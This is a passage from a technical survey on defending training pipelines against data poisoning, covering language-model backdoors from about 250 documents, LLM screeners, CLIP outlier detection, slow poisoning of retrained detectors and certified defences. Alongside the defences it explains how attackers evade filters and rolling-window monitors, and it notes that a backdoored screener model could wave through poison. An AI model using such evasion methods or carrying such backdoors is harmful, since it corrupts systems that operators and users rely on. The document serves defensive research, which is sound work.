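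Souly and colleagues did not try to get their poisoned documents past a filter. Each one contained hundreds of random tokens, which a perplexity check could probably find. They measured how many poisoned documents have to reach the model for the attack to work. How many an attacker has to publish also depends on how many the filters remove.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

Suppose a company collects a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and has a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. No published detector is known to perform this well on unfamiliar poison in web text.

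| | Documents |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and flagged | about 248 |
| Poisoned and missed | 2 or 3 |
| Clean and flagged | about 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. If a reviewer needs one minute per document, checking every flagged document takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Because poisoned documents are so rare, reviewers are also likely to miss some of them.

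The company could instead delete everything the detector flags. It would lose 0.1% of its data, which would hardly affect a language model, and the two or three remaining poisoned documents would be far fewer than the 100 that failed in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Low precision is therefore a serious problem for human review but a minor one for automatic removal, as long as the false positive rate is low. At a rate of 5%, the company would lose 50 million documents. The deleted documents could also be mostly unusual material, such as texts in rare languages.

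### What a filter with 99.9% recall achieves

An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more documents. If the filter catches each one with the same probability, the number needed is:

documents to plant = documents that must get through / (1 − recall)

Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to create a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to supply a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the training data, so they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model.

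Some of the assumptions matter little. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which would raise the final figure to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter removes no clean data, and they acknowledge that real filters would remove a lot of it. The model in the calculation is about 385 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, so applying the starting figure of 250 documents to it is an extrapolation.

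The filter is more useful than the small percentage suggests. If the poison count matters more than the poison rate, as Souly and colleagues found, the filter raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. The attacker must then write and publish a thousand times as many, which gives a search for near-duplicates or for documents from the same few websites more chances to expose them. Reaching that number is not impossible, though. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who fully exploited Wikipedia's copies could poison about 0.27% of a typical language dataset, over 900 times the share in this calculation.

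The most important assumption is that the filter misses each document independently. Documents written by one attacker for one purpose probably resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may well miss them all. The table compares independent misses with the opposite extreme, a filter that catches every document in 999 out of 1,000 attacks and none in the other.

| | Independent misses | All caught or all missed |
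|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 250 planted: chance that at least one gets through | 22% | 0.1% |
| 250 planted: chance that all get through | practically zero | 0.1% |
| 250,000 planted: chance that at least 250 get through | about 50% | 0.1% |

In the second case, planting more documents of the same kind doesn't help the attacker, but 250 are enough if the filter has a blind spot. Real filters probably fall between the two cases. The 0.1% figure also assumes that the attacker finds the blind spot by luck. An attacker who can test drafts on a similar filter will publish only those that pass, and the filter's recall on that attack could then be close to zero. Average recall on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a new attack would need.

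### Outliers among captioned images

Screening has worked best on captioned images. Carlini and colleagues studied datasets for CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tests outlier detectors on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs still available from CC3M. In these tests, the attacker adds a backdoor trigger to some pictures and usually replaces their captions with ones naming a banana.

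The detector first trains a CLIP helper model on the suspect data. It then takes random groups of 1,024 images and compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the group. One of the scores is a simplified form of the local outlier factor:

score(x) = average of dₖ(x) / dₖ(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x

Here dₖ is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the group.

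Poisoned images all contain the backdoor trigger, so their representations lie close together and far from those of clean images. But at a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has only about a 10% chance of sharing its group with another one. When it is the only one, all its neighbours are clean and far away, which makes it an outlier. Local outlier detection therefore benefits when poison is rare, whereas spectral signatures need enough poisoned samples to stand out collectively. The paper reports that local outlier detection still works at poison rates of up to 10%.

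The table gives results for a related score that also adjusts for the number of directions in which the data varies around each image. The ranking score is the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. The last two columns give the attack success rate before and after retraining without the 10% of pairs with the highest scores.

| Attack | Poison rate | Ranking score | Before | After |
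|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.9986 | 100% | 0% |
| Patch with original captions | 0.07% | 0.9706 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 0.9962 | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Warped images | 0.1% | 0.9985 | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Three backdoor triggers, different targets | 0.1% | 0.9876 | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen image | 0.01% | 0.9996 | 100% | 0% |

At this scale, even with a ranking score of 0.9986, about 3,200 clean images score higher than the average poisoned one. Removing 10% of the data discards about 230,000 pairs to eliminate about 230 poisoned ones. For the simple patch, removing 1% was enough. The retrained models were about as accurate as before, but they classified only 16% to 17% of test images correctly, so the effect of losing a small amount of useful data might not have been visible.

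The result depends on the helper model. With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet, the ranking score for the patch with original captions fell from 0.97 to 0.71. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time against the transformer, so the model may have learned the backdoor too weakly for the screening to detect it. An operator can still screen the data with a ResNet and then train a different network on what remains.

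Detection took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning on the same hardware. Training the helper model takes about 100 more hours on one such processor. Because the comparison happens within small groups, detection time grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset. At the same speed, screening 5.85 billion pairs would take about 2,500 processor hours, a small fraction of the compute needed to train a large model. Training a helper model on that much data would take far more compute than the screening.

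### A backdoor that nobody planted

The same paper also reports the detector's scores on the original CC3M data. Many of the highest-scoring images showed only a notice that a picture was no longer available. These images still had their original captions, so they taught the model nothing useful. An ordinary data-quality problem like this may explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

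The search also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These pictures made up about 0.03% of the data, more than the share needed to plant a backdoor with a patch. The researchers then searched their own model for a small pattern that would make it match any picture to this caption, and found one that worked on 92% of test images. In a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind, they found another that worked on 99%.

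This is good but not conclusive evidence that repetition alone can create something like a backdoor. This kind of search looks for any pattern that works, and it can sometimes find one in a model without a backdoor. The pictures were worth removing either way, and a detector for web data does not have to determine whether anyone acted deliberately. A check for near-duplicates might have found the cakes with less computation.

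### A classifier for altered images

Gupta and Passerone propose checking automatically collected images with a classifier before training. The classifier works on representations from ImageBind, a public model with 1.2 billion parameters. As an earlier section described, it perfectly separated clean images from images with one kind of computed noise. They also tested it on about 176,000 images from three collections, two of which contained only faces. The best version did well on all three collections when the noise was the kind it had been trained on.

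The classifier was noticeably weaker against a different method that looks for the smallest change capable of fooling a model. Gupta and Passerone therefore suggest using a group of classifiers, one for each known attack, but this would not cover unknown attacks. More importantly, they never trained a model on the altered images. They chose the noise because it fools a model that is already trained, and the tests do not show that it would plant a backdoor in a new one. The results show that ImageBind representations reveal certain kinds of noise, but give little evidence of how well the classifier would protect a model.

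### When filtering made almost no difference

In the SafeTune tests on hardware designs, described earlier, filtering the training data lowered attack success by only two or three percentage points. Rezakhani and colleagues used a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 samples, far smaller than a web dataset. The task should have been easy, because the filter had trained on variants of the same examples it had to find. When users' instructions were also reworded, adding the filter lowered attack success only from 37% to 33% on one model and from 40% to 37% on the other.

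Across 125 test instructions, filtering alone prevented only about four successful attacks on one model and two or three on the other, which could easily be chance. For one of the five circuit types, the attack still worked every time on both models. After filtering, the models wrote correct designs about as often as before.

The paper doesn't report the filter's recall, so the reason it failed is uncertain. The finding by Souly and colleagues suggests one explanation. If the filter caught most of the malicious designs but left enough for the model to learn the backdoor, attack success would hardly change.

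### Language models as screeners

A language model can read each document and judge whether it looks like an attempt to influence a model. Cost is not the main obstacle. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two, so the cost of screening relative to training is:

screening cost / training cost ≈ parameters of the screener / (3 × parameters of the new model)

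A screener with 5 billion parameters could process all the training data for a model with 5 trillion parameters using about 1/3,000 of the compute needed for training. A screener as large as the new model would add about a third to the training compute. A pipeline could run a small model on every document and a larger one on the documents that the small model flags as doubtful.

It is much less clear that a screener would recognise the poison. When documents share only a topic or an odd turn of phrase, each one can look normal by itself, and a screener that reads them separately cannot detect the repetition. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language model that judged the quality of examples was among the filters that mostly found no poison. Banerjee and Aarne also cite *Phantom Transfer*, a February 2026 paper in which a poisoned dataset survived eleven data-level defences,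 and report that a language model failed to filter out the poison even when told exactly how the attack worked.

Banerjee and Aarne think screening is more promising when investigators already know what the backdoor does, such as producing insecure code. Investigators can then ask a screener to find the documents that teach this behaviour. Like a search for known signatures, this is most useful after an incident, though a company could also do it in advance for a short list of especially dangerous behaviours. It may miss attacks that plant a behaviour without showing it in any document.

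The screener also needs protection. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model can pass its faults to a successor trained on text it wrote. A screener trained on the web pages that the suspect data came from could have a similar fault and approve documents containing the phrase it was poisoned to respond to. A screener from a different developer would reduce this risk, although both developers may have trained on many of the same pages.

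### What dataset makers disclose

Developers of large public image collections describe their filters in some detail. According to Gupta and Passerone's comparison, LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, selected from 20 to 30 billion candidates by removing broken and duplicate images and then using CLIP to remove pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly. DataComp, a project for comparing such filters, offers a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, from which its standard method selects about 1 billion. For the image model DINOv2, 142 million of 1.2 billion web images were selected by their similarity to pictures in trusted collections.

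These filters select for quality, and none of the listed steps tests for poison, though they could still catch some of it. If an attacker buys a domain and replaces a picture with one unrelated to its caption, a caption check would catch the change, but only if the company repeats the check after downloading, because the dataset's makers checked the original picture. A suitable picture with a small patch added would probably still match its caption and resemble the trusted pictures.

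Companies that train language models have a reason to keep the details of their filters secret, since publishing them would help attackers get past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check the private data for later training stages less strictly than public web data, but they give no measurements. A company could test its filters by planting poisoned examples in its data, and publish the results without describing how the filters work. The results could include how much of the poison the filters catch, how much clean data they remove, and whether a model trained on the remaining data still has a backdoor. Outsiders could then compare different companies' screening, but only for the kinds of poison each company chose to plant.

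## Slow poisoning across many retraining runs

Most of the detectors described so far judge one batch or dataset at a time. A pipeline that retrains every night gives an attacker many chances to add poison, so no single addition has to be large. Suppose the sign company trains on the past 30 days of photographs. If an attacker gets two poisoned photographs into training each day, the training set contains 60 after a month. Each day's two are among 6,000 training photographs and raise the share of speed limit labels by about 0.03 percentage points, while that share normally varies by about 0.5 points. Sixty may not be enough to plant a backdoor among 180,000 photographs, but Souly and colleagues found that for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

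### A standard that moves with the data

Repetition also changes what the pipeline treats as normal. Under the seven-day rolling rule, each accepted batch becomes part of the standard for the next one. Suppose a statistic rises by s every day, and ignore random variation. The last seven values then lie between s and 7s below the new one. Their mean is 4s below it and their standard deviation is 2s:

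deviation = 4s / 2s = 2 standard deviations

The size of the step cancels out, so a steady rise never triggers an alarm at a limit of 3, however fast it is. Dividing by six instead of seven in the standard deviation, as the earlier examples did, gives a ratio of 1.85. But the attacker has to start with a small step, because the detector compares the first step with a window of ordinary days. If the statistic normally has a standard deviation of 2, a rise of 1 a day begins with a step of half a standard deviation.

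Comparing each batch with the previous one has the same weakness. In the earlier brightness example, making the whole change in one batch gave a population stability index of 0.063. If an attacker spreads that change evenly over 20 days, the index from one day to the next stays below 0.0002. The index grows roughly with the square of the shift, so each of the 20 steps scores about 1/400 as much as the full change.

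### Fixed references and cumulative sums

The remedy is to compare new batches with a fixed baseline. If the statistic had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2 in a trusted period, a limit of 3 standard deviations flags any value above 106. A statistic that starts at 100 and rises by 1 a day exceeds that limit on the seventh day.

A fixed limit still misses a shift that stays small. A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations over time:

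Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ) − k)

Here xₜ is the new value, μ is the reference mean and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The table uses μ = 100, k = 1 and h = 10, and again leaves out random variation.

| Change in the statistic | Fixed limit of 106 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 a day | Day 7 | Day 6 |
| Rises by 0.2 a day | Day 31 | Day 15 |
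| Jumps by 2 and stays there | No alarm | Day 11 |
| Jumps by 1 and stays there | No alarm | No alarm |

The faster response doesn't cause more false alarms. If ordinary values vary independently and follow a normal distribution, these settings give a false alarm about once in 900 batches, while the fixed limit gives one about every 740. But an attacker who keeps the shift below the allowance k escapes both tests, and two photographs a day would easily keep it below k.

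Both tests also flag legitimate drift. Photographs get brighter between January and June, so comparing new images with a January reference will trigger an alarm every spring. The operator then has to set a new reference, and if an attacker caused part of the change, the new reference will include that part. It therefore makes sense to update the reference only after someone has inspected the data that triggered the alarm. For features with a known yearly pattern, it is better to compare this June's data with last June's than with January's.

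### Poisoning a network monitor over several weeks

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied slow poisoning of a detector that looks for unusual traffic on an internet backbone. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic on the network's links normally varies most. It flags a measurement if too much of it lies outside those directions. Each week it retrains on the previous week's data, minus whatever it flagged.

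The attacker wants to flood one route with traffic later without being noticed. To prepare, the attacker sends junk traffic along that route, adding more when it is already busy. This increases the variance of the route's traffic, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the full results of tests on Abilene, an American research network with 144 routes between 12 sites. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After one week of junk traffic, it missed 28% if the average load on the affected links had risen by 10%, and 50% if the load had risen by about 18%. In the slow attack, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks when the load grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week. The detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic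 in the slower attacks. In the fastest attack it rejected much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to about 5% after a month of retraining on the traffic it had let through.

Nelson contrasts the 18% needed in a single week with 5% growth over three weeks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because three rises of 5% compound to about 16%. The slow attack's advantage is that there is no large jump in any single week. The two results also come from different data. The slow attacks ran on simulated traffic without long-term drift, because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly even without an attacker.

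The proposed defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance with a measure that a few extreme values hardly affect:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median of all x|

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a median of 3 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1, and both would stay the same if the 100 were a million. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians. When the junk traffic grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original detector missed more than 50%. When the junk traffic grew faster, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell because it rejected more and more of that traffic. It did almost as well as the original on clean data. But the attacks were designed against ordinary PCA, and Nelson leaves open what an attack designed against ANTIDOTE could achieve.

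### How far an attacker can move a centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) mathematically analysed a simpler detector, which accepts any sample within a distance r of the average of its training data. The attacker wants it to accept a target far outside that sphere. The attacker's best sample is at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, and with n samples in memory the centre moves by r/n. The attacker then places the next sample at the new edge.

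If the detector keeps all its data, n grows and each step is smaller than the last, but if it keeps a fixed number of samples, the steps stay the same size. The table assumes that the detector starts with 1,000 samples, that all new samples come from the attacker, and that each new sample in the fixed window replaces one at the current centre.

| Distance the centre has to move | Samples needed, all data kept | Samples needed, fixed window |
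|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

When a detector is trained on all past data, the number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to shift it. The number grows only in proportion to that distance if the company trains on a recent window, such as the past 30 days. Keeping everything would make the attack much harder, but the detector would also be slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data.

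Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the data puts a ceiling on the damage. Each clean sample pulls the centre back towards its original position, and the further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull. If a share v of new samples comes from the attacker and the detector accepts all clean ones, the two forces balance when the centre has moved by:

v / (1 − v) radii

With a share of 5%, the centre stops after 0.05 radii, and with 50% it stops after one radius, however long the attack lasts. An operator can also stop the attack by halting updates when false alarms become too common, because as the centre moves, the detector rejects more clean samples on the side it moves away from. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the exact state of the detector, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

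The result covers one simple detector, and resistance to poisoning varies between designs. *Poisoning Attacks agains Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019) estimates the fewest samples needed to defeat a different detector, the one-class support vector machine. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports that autoencoders retrained on signals from industrial plants are fairly robust to poisoning.

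### Models built from many clients' data

A limit on each source's share is harder to apply when few sources report the behaviour in question. The security company F-Secure met this problem with a model that looks for suspicious program launches on customers' computers. Word starting a command prompt, for example, is a common sign of an attack. Each computer counts which programs start which others over a recent window of time, and a central server regularly adds up the counts. A pair of programs gets the score:

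score = P(A starts B) / (P(A starts any program) × P(any program starts B))

A low score means two common programs rarely occur together. An attacker who controls one computer can report thousands of launches of a rare pair, so the next model treats the pair as normal.

In Patel's (2021) tests with data from 3,149 computers, described in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, discarding the largest 10% of counts for each pair did not stop a lone attacker. At most five honest computers reported the target pairs, so the attacker's report made six at most. Because 10% of six is less than one, the server discarded nothing. Discarding the largest half worked, as did using the median. But according to Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, spreading the attack over a few computers defeats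 essentially all methods of this kind. If six compromised computers report the pair, they outnumber the five honest ones and determine the median.

F-Secure's own defence inspects each computer's report before adding it to the total. It sorts the launches into nine bands by how unusual they are. For each band it records the share of all launches that fall there and the share that belongs to the most frequent pair, which gives 18 numbers per computer. An elliptic envelope then measures how far these numbers lie from those of normal computers:

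distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x holds the 18 numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for normal computers. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to differences in numbers that vary widely among normal computers. Marchal and colleagues report that this method stopped the attacks better than the others they tried and did less harm to the model. A method based on clustering wrongly flagged many computers when few or none were compromised. However, the attacks were meant to succeed in a single update, so these results don't show how well the envelope would handle counts that rise slowly.

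### Provoking a retraining run

An attacker can also exploit a retraining trigger that responds to drift. In the brightness example, about 1,100 extra bright photographs would push the stability index above 0.05 and start a run. These photographs can be harmless and correctly labelled, because they only need to make the company train soon after the poison arrives, before anyone has examined it. They would probably set off the row-count warning described earlier, but not the row-count error. If the number of runs is limited, an attacker can also use them up, as false alarms did in Dasari's simulations.

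Some pipelines also use their drift detector to choose new training samples. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulates a company whose analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs. The company also adds unusual programs, correctly labelled, to its training data. The attacker computes a backdoor trigger to make malware look harmless and adds it to harmless programs. The simulation assumes that the most unusual of these programs enter the training data. To evade detection, malware with the same trigger must then be classified as harmless and not be among the 500 programs that analysts inspect.

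More poison sometimes lowered the attack's overall success. The drift detectors in these cases used an autoencoder, which has to keep different samples apart to reconstruct them. When it had many poisoned programs to separate, it moved samples with the backdoor trigger away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look more unusual.

Much of the attack's success did not depend on the poison. In tests on Windows programs against the classifier alone, the same modification got malware past an unpoisoned classifier 78% of the time under the tightest limit on changes, and 1,000 poisoned samples raised this to 86%. Under looser limits, it worked at least 97% of the time without poison. The simulation also assumed that every program added to the training data came from the attacker.

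It is still hard to tell an attack from natural drift, because both can produce the same statistics. The source of a change is often more informative than its size. Longer days, for example, brighten nearly every driver's photographs. If a change disappears when the company leaves out 20 accounts, those accounts are worth examining, though the explanation may still be innocent, such as a new phone that only a few drivers own.

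### Poisoning through user feedback

A model that learns from its users' reactions lets outsiders add directly to its training data. Nelson tested this on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the emails its users receive. In the attack, which is the kind RONI is meant to stop, the attacker sends messages full of everyday words, and users mark them as spam. With an initial training set of 10,000 emails, 101 such messages made the filter unusable. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they were all correct. The attacker could also spread the 101 messages over several weeks.

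Chatbots that learn from ratings have a similar weakness because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, users can rate bad answers as good. Limiting each user's share of all ratings gives little protection against an attacker who targets only one subject. Suppose a company collects 100,000 ratings a week, 800 of them on a certain medicine, and one person supplies 500 of those 800. That person accounts for 0.5% of all ratings but 62.5% of the ratings on the medicine. The company should therefore also limit each user's share within each subject, although an attacker with many accounts can get around both limits.

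### Defences that use time

Holding new data back before training gives people time to notice a problem, but if nobody notices the poison, the delay only postpones the backdoor. Suppose the attacker uploads two poisoned training photographs a day and someone discovers this on day 20. Without a delay, 40 have already reached training. With a delay of 14 days, only the 12 from the first six days have, and the company can delete the rest. The delay also keeps the model two weeks behind at all times, which is acceptable for road signs but probably not for payment fraud.

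Limits on each source make slow poisoning more work. If the company accepts at most 10 photographs of any one type of sign from each account in 30 days, an attacker who needs 60 photographs of stop signs in that period has to run six accounts. The company should count photographs by how a trusted model classifies them, not by their submitted labels, because the attacker chooses those labels. The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

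Old snapshots can supply both a fixed reference and an uncontaminated model. A model from before the attack has never learned to associate the yellow square with the attacker's label, so it should classify the attacker's photographs as stop signs and expose their false labels. Last night's model may already predict those false labels. The old model's predictions will also differ from the correct labels for signs introduced since the snapshot, and the old model won't help if the attack began before the snapshot.

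*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes measuring attacks by time instead of by the number of poisoned samples. Earliness is how long before training the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If poison arrived from 10 to 14 June and the company trains on 20 June, the attack has an earliness of 10 days and a duration of about 5 days. These measures suit sources where uploading 10,000 samples in an afternoon is as easy as uploading 10, but keeping an attack hidden for months is hard. Slow poisoning is the difficult case because its duration is long by design. The measures depend on honest timestamps, so the company should record when it received each photograph rather than rely on the date stored in the file, which the attacker can change.

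## What can be proved about detection

Testing a detector shows only how well it works against the attacks researchers chose, and an attacker can use a different one, as Koh and colleagues did against five outlier filters. A guarantee covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Kloft and Laskov, for example, proved a limit on how far an attacker can move a detector's centre. But a guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails, so an operator has to check them before relying on it.

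### A limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a pipeline that removes outliers and trains a classifier on the rest. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and can add samples but not alter existing ones. They also assume that:

- the loss is never negative and is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum;
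- the model's loss on the clean training samples is close to its loss on new samples;
- the filter removes few clean samples that matter to the model.

Let F be the set of all possible samples that the filter would accept, and ε the number of poisoned samples per clean one. Then for any reference model θ, whatever the attacker does:

loss on new samples ≲ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any sample in F

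Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total can't exceed θ's. Each poisoned sample adds to θ's total at most the largest loss θ has anywhere in F. The trained model's loss on the clean samples alone is no higher than its total, because no poisoned sample has a negative loss.

Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a largest loss of 0.2 in F. With 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Under the loss function that Steinhardt and colleagues used, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 9%. If F also contained a sample with a loss of 5, the limit would be 1.53, which is useless as a limit on the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

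Because the limit holds for every reference model, the paper's algorithm searches for the one that gives the lowest limit. It repeatedly finds the accepted sample with the highest loss and adjusts the model to it. The samples it finds also form an attack, which shows how close to the limit an attacker can get.

### Where the filter gets its centres

The tests combined the sphere and slab rules, which both measure distance from class centres. The table gives the error rate of a linear classifier trained on 30 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. The first results column gives a proved limit on that rate, and the second gives the rate an actual attack achieved.

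| Dataset | Centres from clean data: error at most | Centres from poisoned data: error reached |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 7% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 10% | 22% |

The attacker can't change F, the set of samples the defence accepts, when the centres come from clean data. But when the centres are estimated from the batch itself, the poison moves a centre and tilts the line between the two. The slab rule then accepts samples far on the wrong side, which raises the largest loss in F. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets when there were at most 5 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. An operator could take the centres from a separate trusted set, but Koh and colleagues warn that such defences are especially vulnerable if an attacker gets poison into that set.

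A filter that uses the true centres does not protect every dataset. On IMDB film reviews, 3 poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23% even with such a filter. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the rating, which gives the attacker a wide choice of poisoned reviews that lie inside F.

Calculating the limit requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage. The limit doesn't apply to a neural network trained as a whole, because the loss is then not convex. It can apply to a pipeline that retrains only a linear last layer, as in the test on dogs and fish. Most importantly for the sign company, it limits only the average loss on ordinary inputs, so a model that misreads only stop signs with a yellow square could stay well within it.

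### What RPP computes and certifies

RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation) does concern backdoors. Lin and colleagues present it as the first certified detector of poisoned training samples. They train a helper model on the suspect data, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and repeat this J times, usually three:

score(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + noiseⱼ)|

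Here pₖ is the helper model's probability for class k. Suppose the model gives a poisoned photograph a probability of 0.99 for "speed limit", and 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 when noise is added. If no other class changes more, the photograph's score is 0.02. A clean photograph whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.70 scores 0.40. RPP flags low scores because a strong backdoor keeps the prediction stable.

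The first guarantee is that the calibration threshold explained earlier limits false positives, provided that the clean images in the batch come from the same distribution as the calibration images. With 100 calibration images and a chosen false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and the chance that RPP flags a new clean image is 6/101, or 5.9%.

Tests on held-out clean images confirmed this, but in the detection tests the false positive rate reached 31.2% at the same setting. The rate stayed at or below 13.7% in a further test where the calibration images had the same class imbalance as the training set, so mismatched calibration data probably explains part of the excess. The assumption would also fail if the helper model had trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images.

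The second guarantee concerns detection. It assumes that the attacker adds a pattern δ to the image, that noise lowers the model's probability for the attacker's label on the poisoned image, and that the original image with noise receives that label with a probability of at most p̄. Lin and colleagues claim that RPP is then certain to flag the poisoned image if:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)]

The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and p is the model's probability for the attacker's label on the poisoned image. ζ is an upper limit on the image's score, set to the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.49 and p̄ = 0.05, the minimum size is 1.64. A yellow square that lowers the blue value of 25 pixels by 0.5 has a size of √(25 × 0.25) = 2.5, so the claim covers it. A companion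 formula gives a maximum size of 3.97 for this example.

The published proof appears to establish something weaker. It shows that a poisoned image's score is at least:

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ)

For the yellow square, this minimum is 0.19. The actual score could be 0.3, which RPP would flag, or 0.6, which it would not. To guarantee detection, the proof would have to show that the score stays below the threshold, but it only shows how low the score can go. For a pattern of size 1, the minimum is 0.73, so in this example the proof shows that RPP would miss the image. An operator also can't calculate the certificate for an unknown attack, because the calculation requires the backdoor trigger.

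### RPP on imbalanced data

The case for RPP therefore depends mainly on its tests. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and labelled poisoned images from the small classes as members of the large one. They found that backdoors are easier to plant in such data. The table shows their results averaged over ten attacks and includes confusion training for comparison.

| Largest class / smallest class | RPP recall | RPP false positive rate | Confusion training recall |
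|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9% | 83% |
| 2 | 91% | 11% | 75% |
| 10 | 86% | 11% | 47% |
| 100 | 71% | 13% | 4% |
| 200 | 59% | 13% | 0% |

RPP deteriorates much more slowly, probably because it scores each image separately without using class statistics. At a ratio of 200, the best of the 12 rival detectors averaged 43% recall. But RPP's false positive rate is high for nightly use. Even at RPP's rates for balanced data, the sign company would find 57 of its 60 poisoned photographs and lose about 540 clean ones.

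The main certification tests used backdoor triggers of size 0.8 or larger. Smaller triggers usually produced weak backdoors at low poison rates, but at a poison rate of 10%, attacks using them succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against these attacks, RPP's recall was 99.7% on balanced data and 46.5% on data with an imbalance ratio of 200. RPP needs a helper model that has learned the backdoor. The tests didn't include attacks with several triggers or several target labels.

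### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that detection is impossible in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. Robust statistics can separate corrupted samples from clean ones by assuming something about the clean distribution, such as that it is roughly normal, but nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs.

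A detector that sees only the data cannot distinguish poisoned photographs from identical honest ones. Suppose a road authority puts yellow inspection stickers on some speed limit signs and on no other signs, and honest drivers upload 60 correctly labeled photographs of the stickered signs. Now suppose instead that the stickers don't exist, and an attacker creates the same 60 image files by editing in yellow squares and uploads them with the same labels. If the detector flags 50 of the photographs, it finds 83% of the poison when there is an attack, but discards 83% of the honest photographs when there isn't. The trained model is also the same in both cases, and it may read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

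Khaddaj and colleagues built a version of this with ImageNet by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can produce the answer "tennis ball" in a model trained on the unaltered data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that act as backdoors in public models trained on clean data. The birthday cakes that *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports in a web dataset may be another natural case.

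The argument is convincing, but it applies only to detection from the data alone. Upload records or a look at the actual signs would settle the sticker example. The original attack on the sign company is also easier to detect, because its photographs show stop signs labelled "speed limit". A detector can use that contradiction only if it assumes that clean labels match the pictures.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength as the effect of one more training sample with the feature:

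strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

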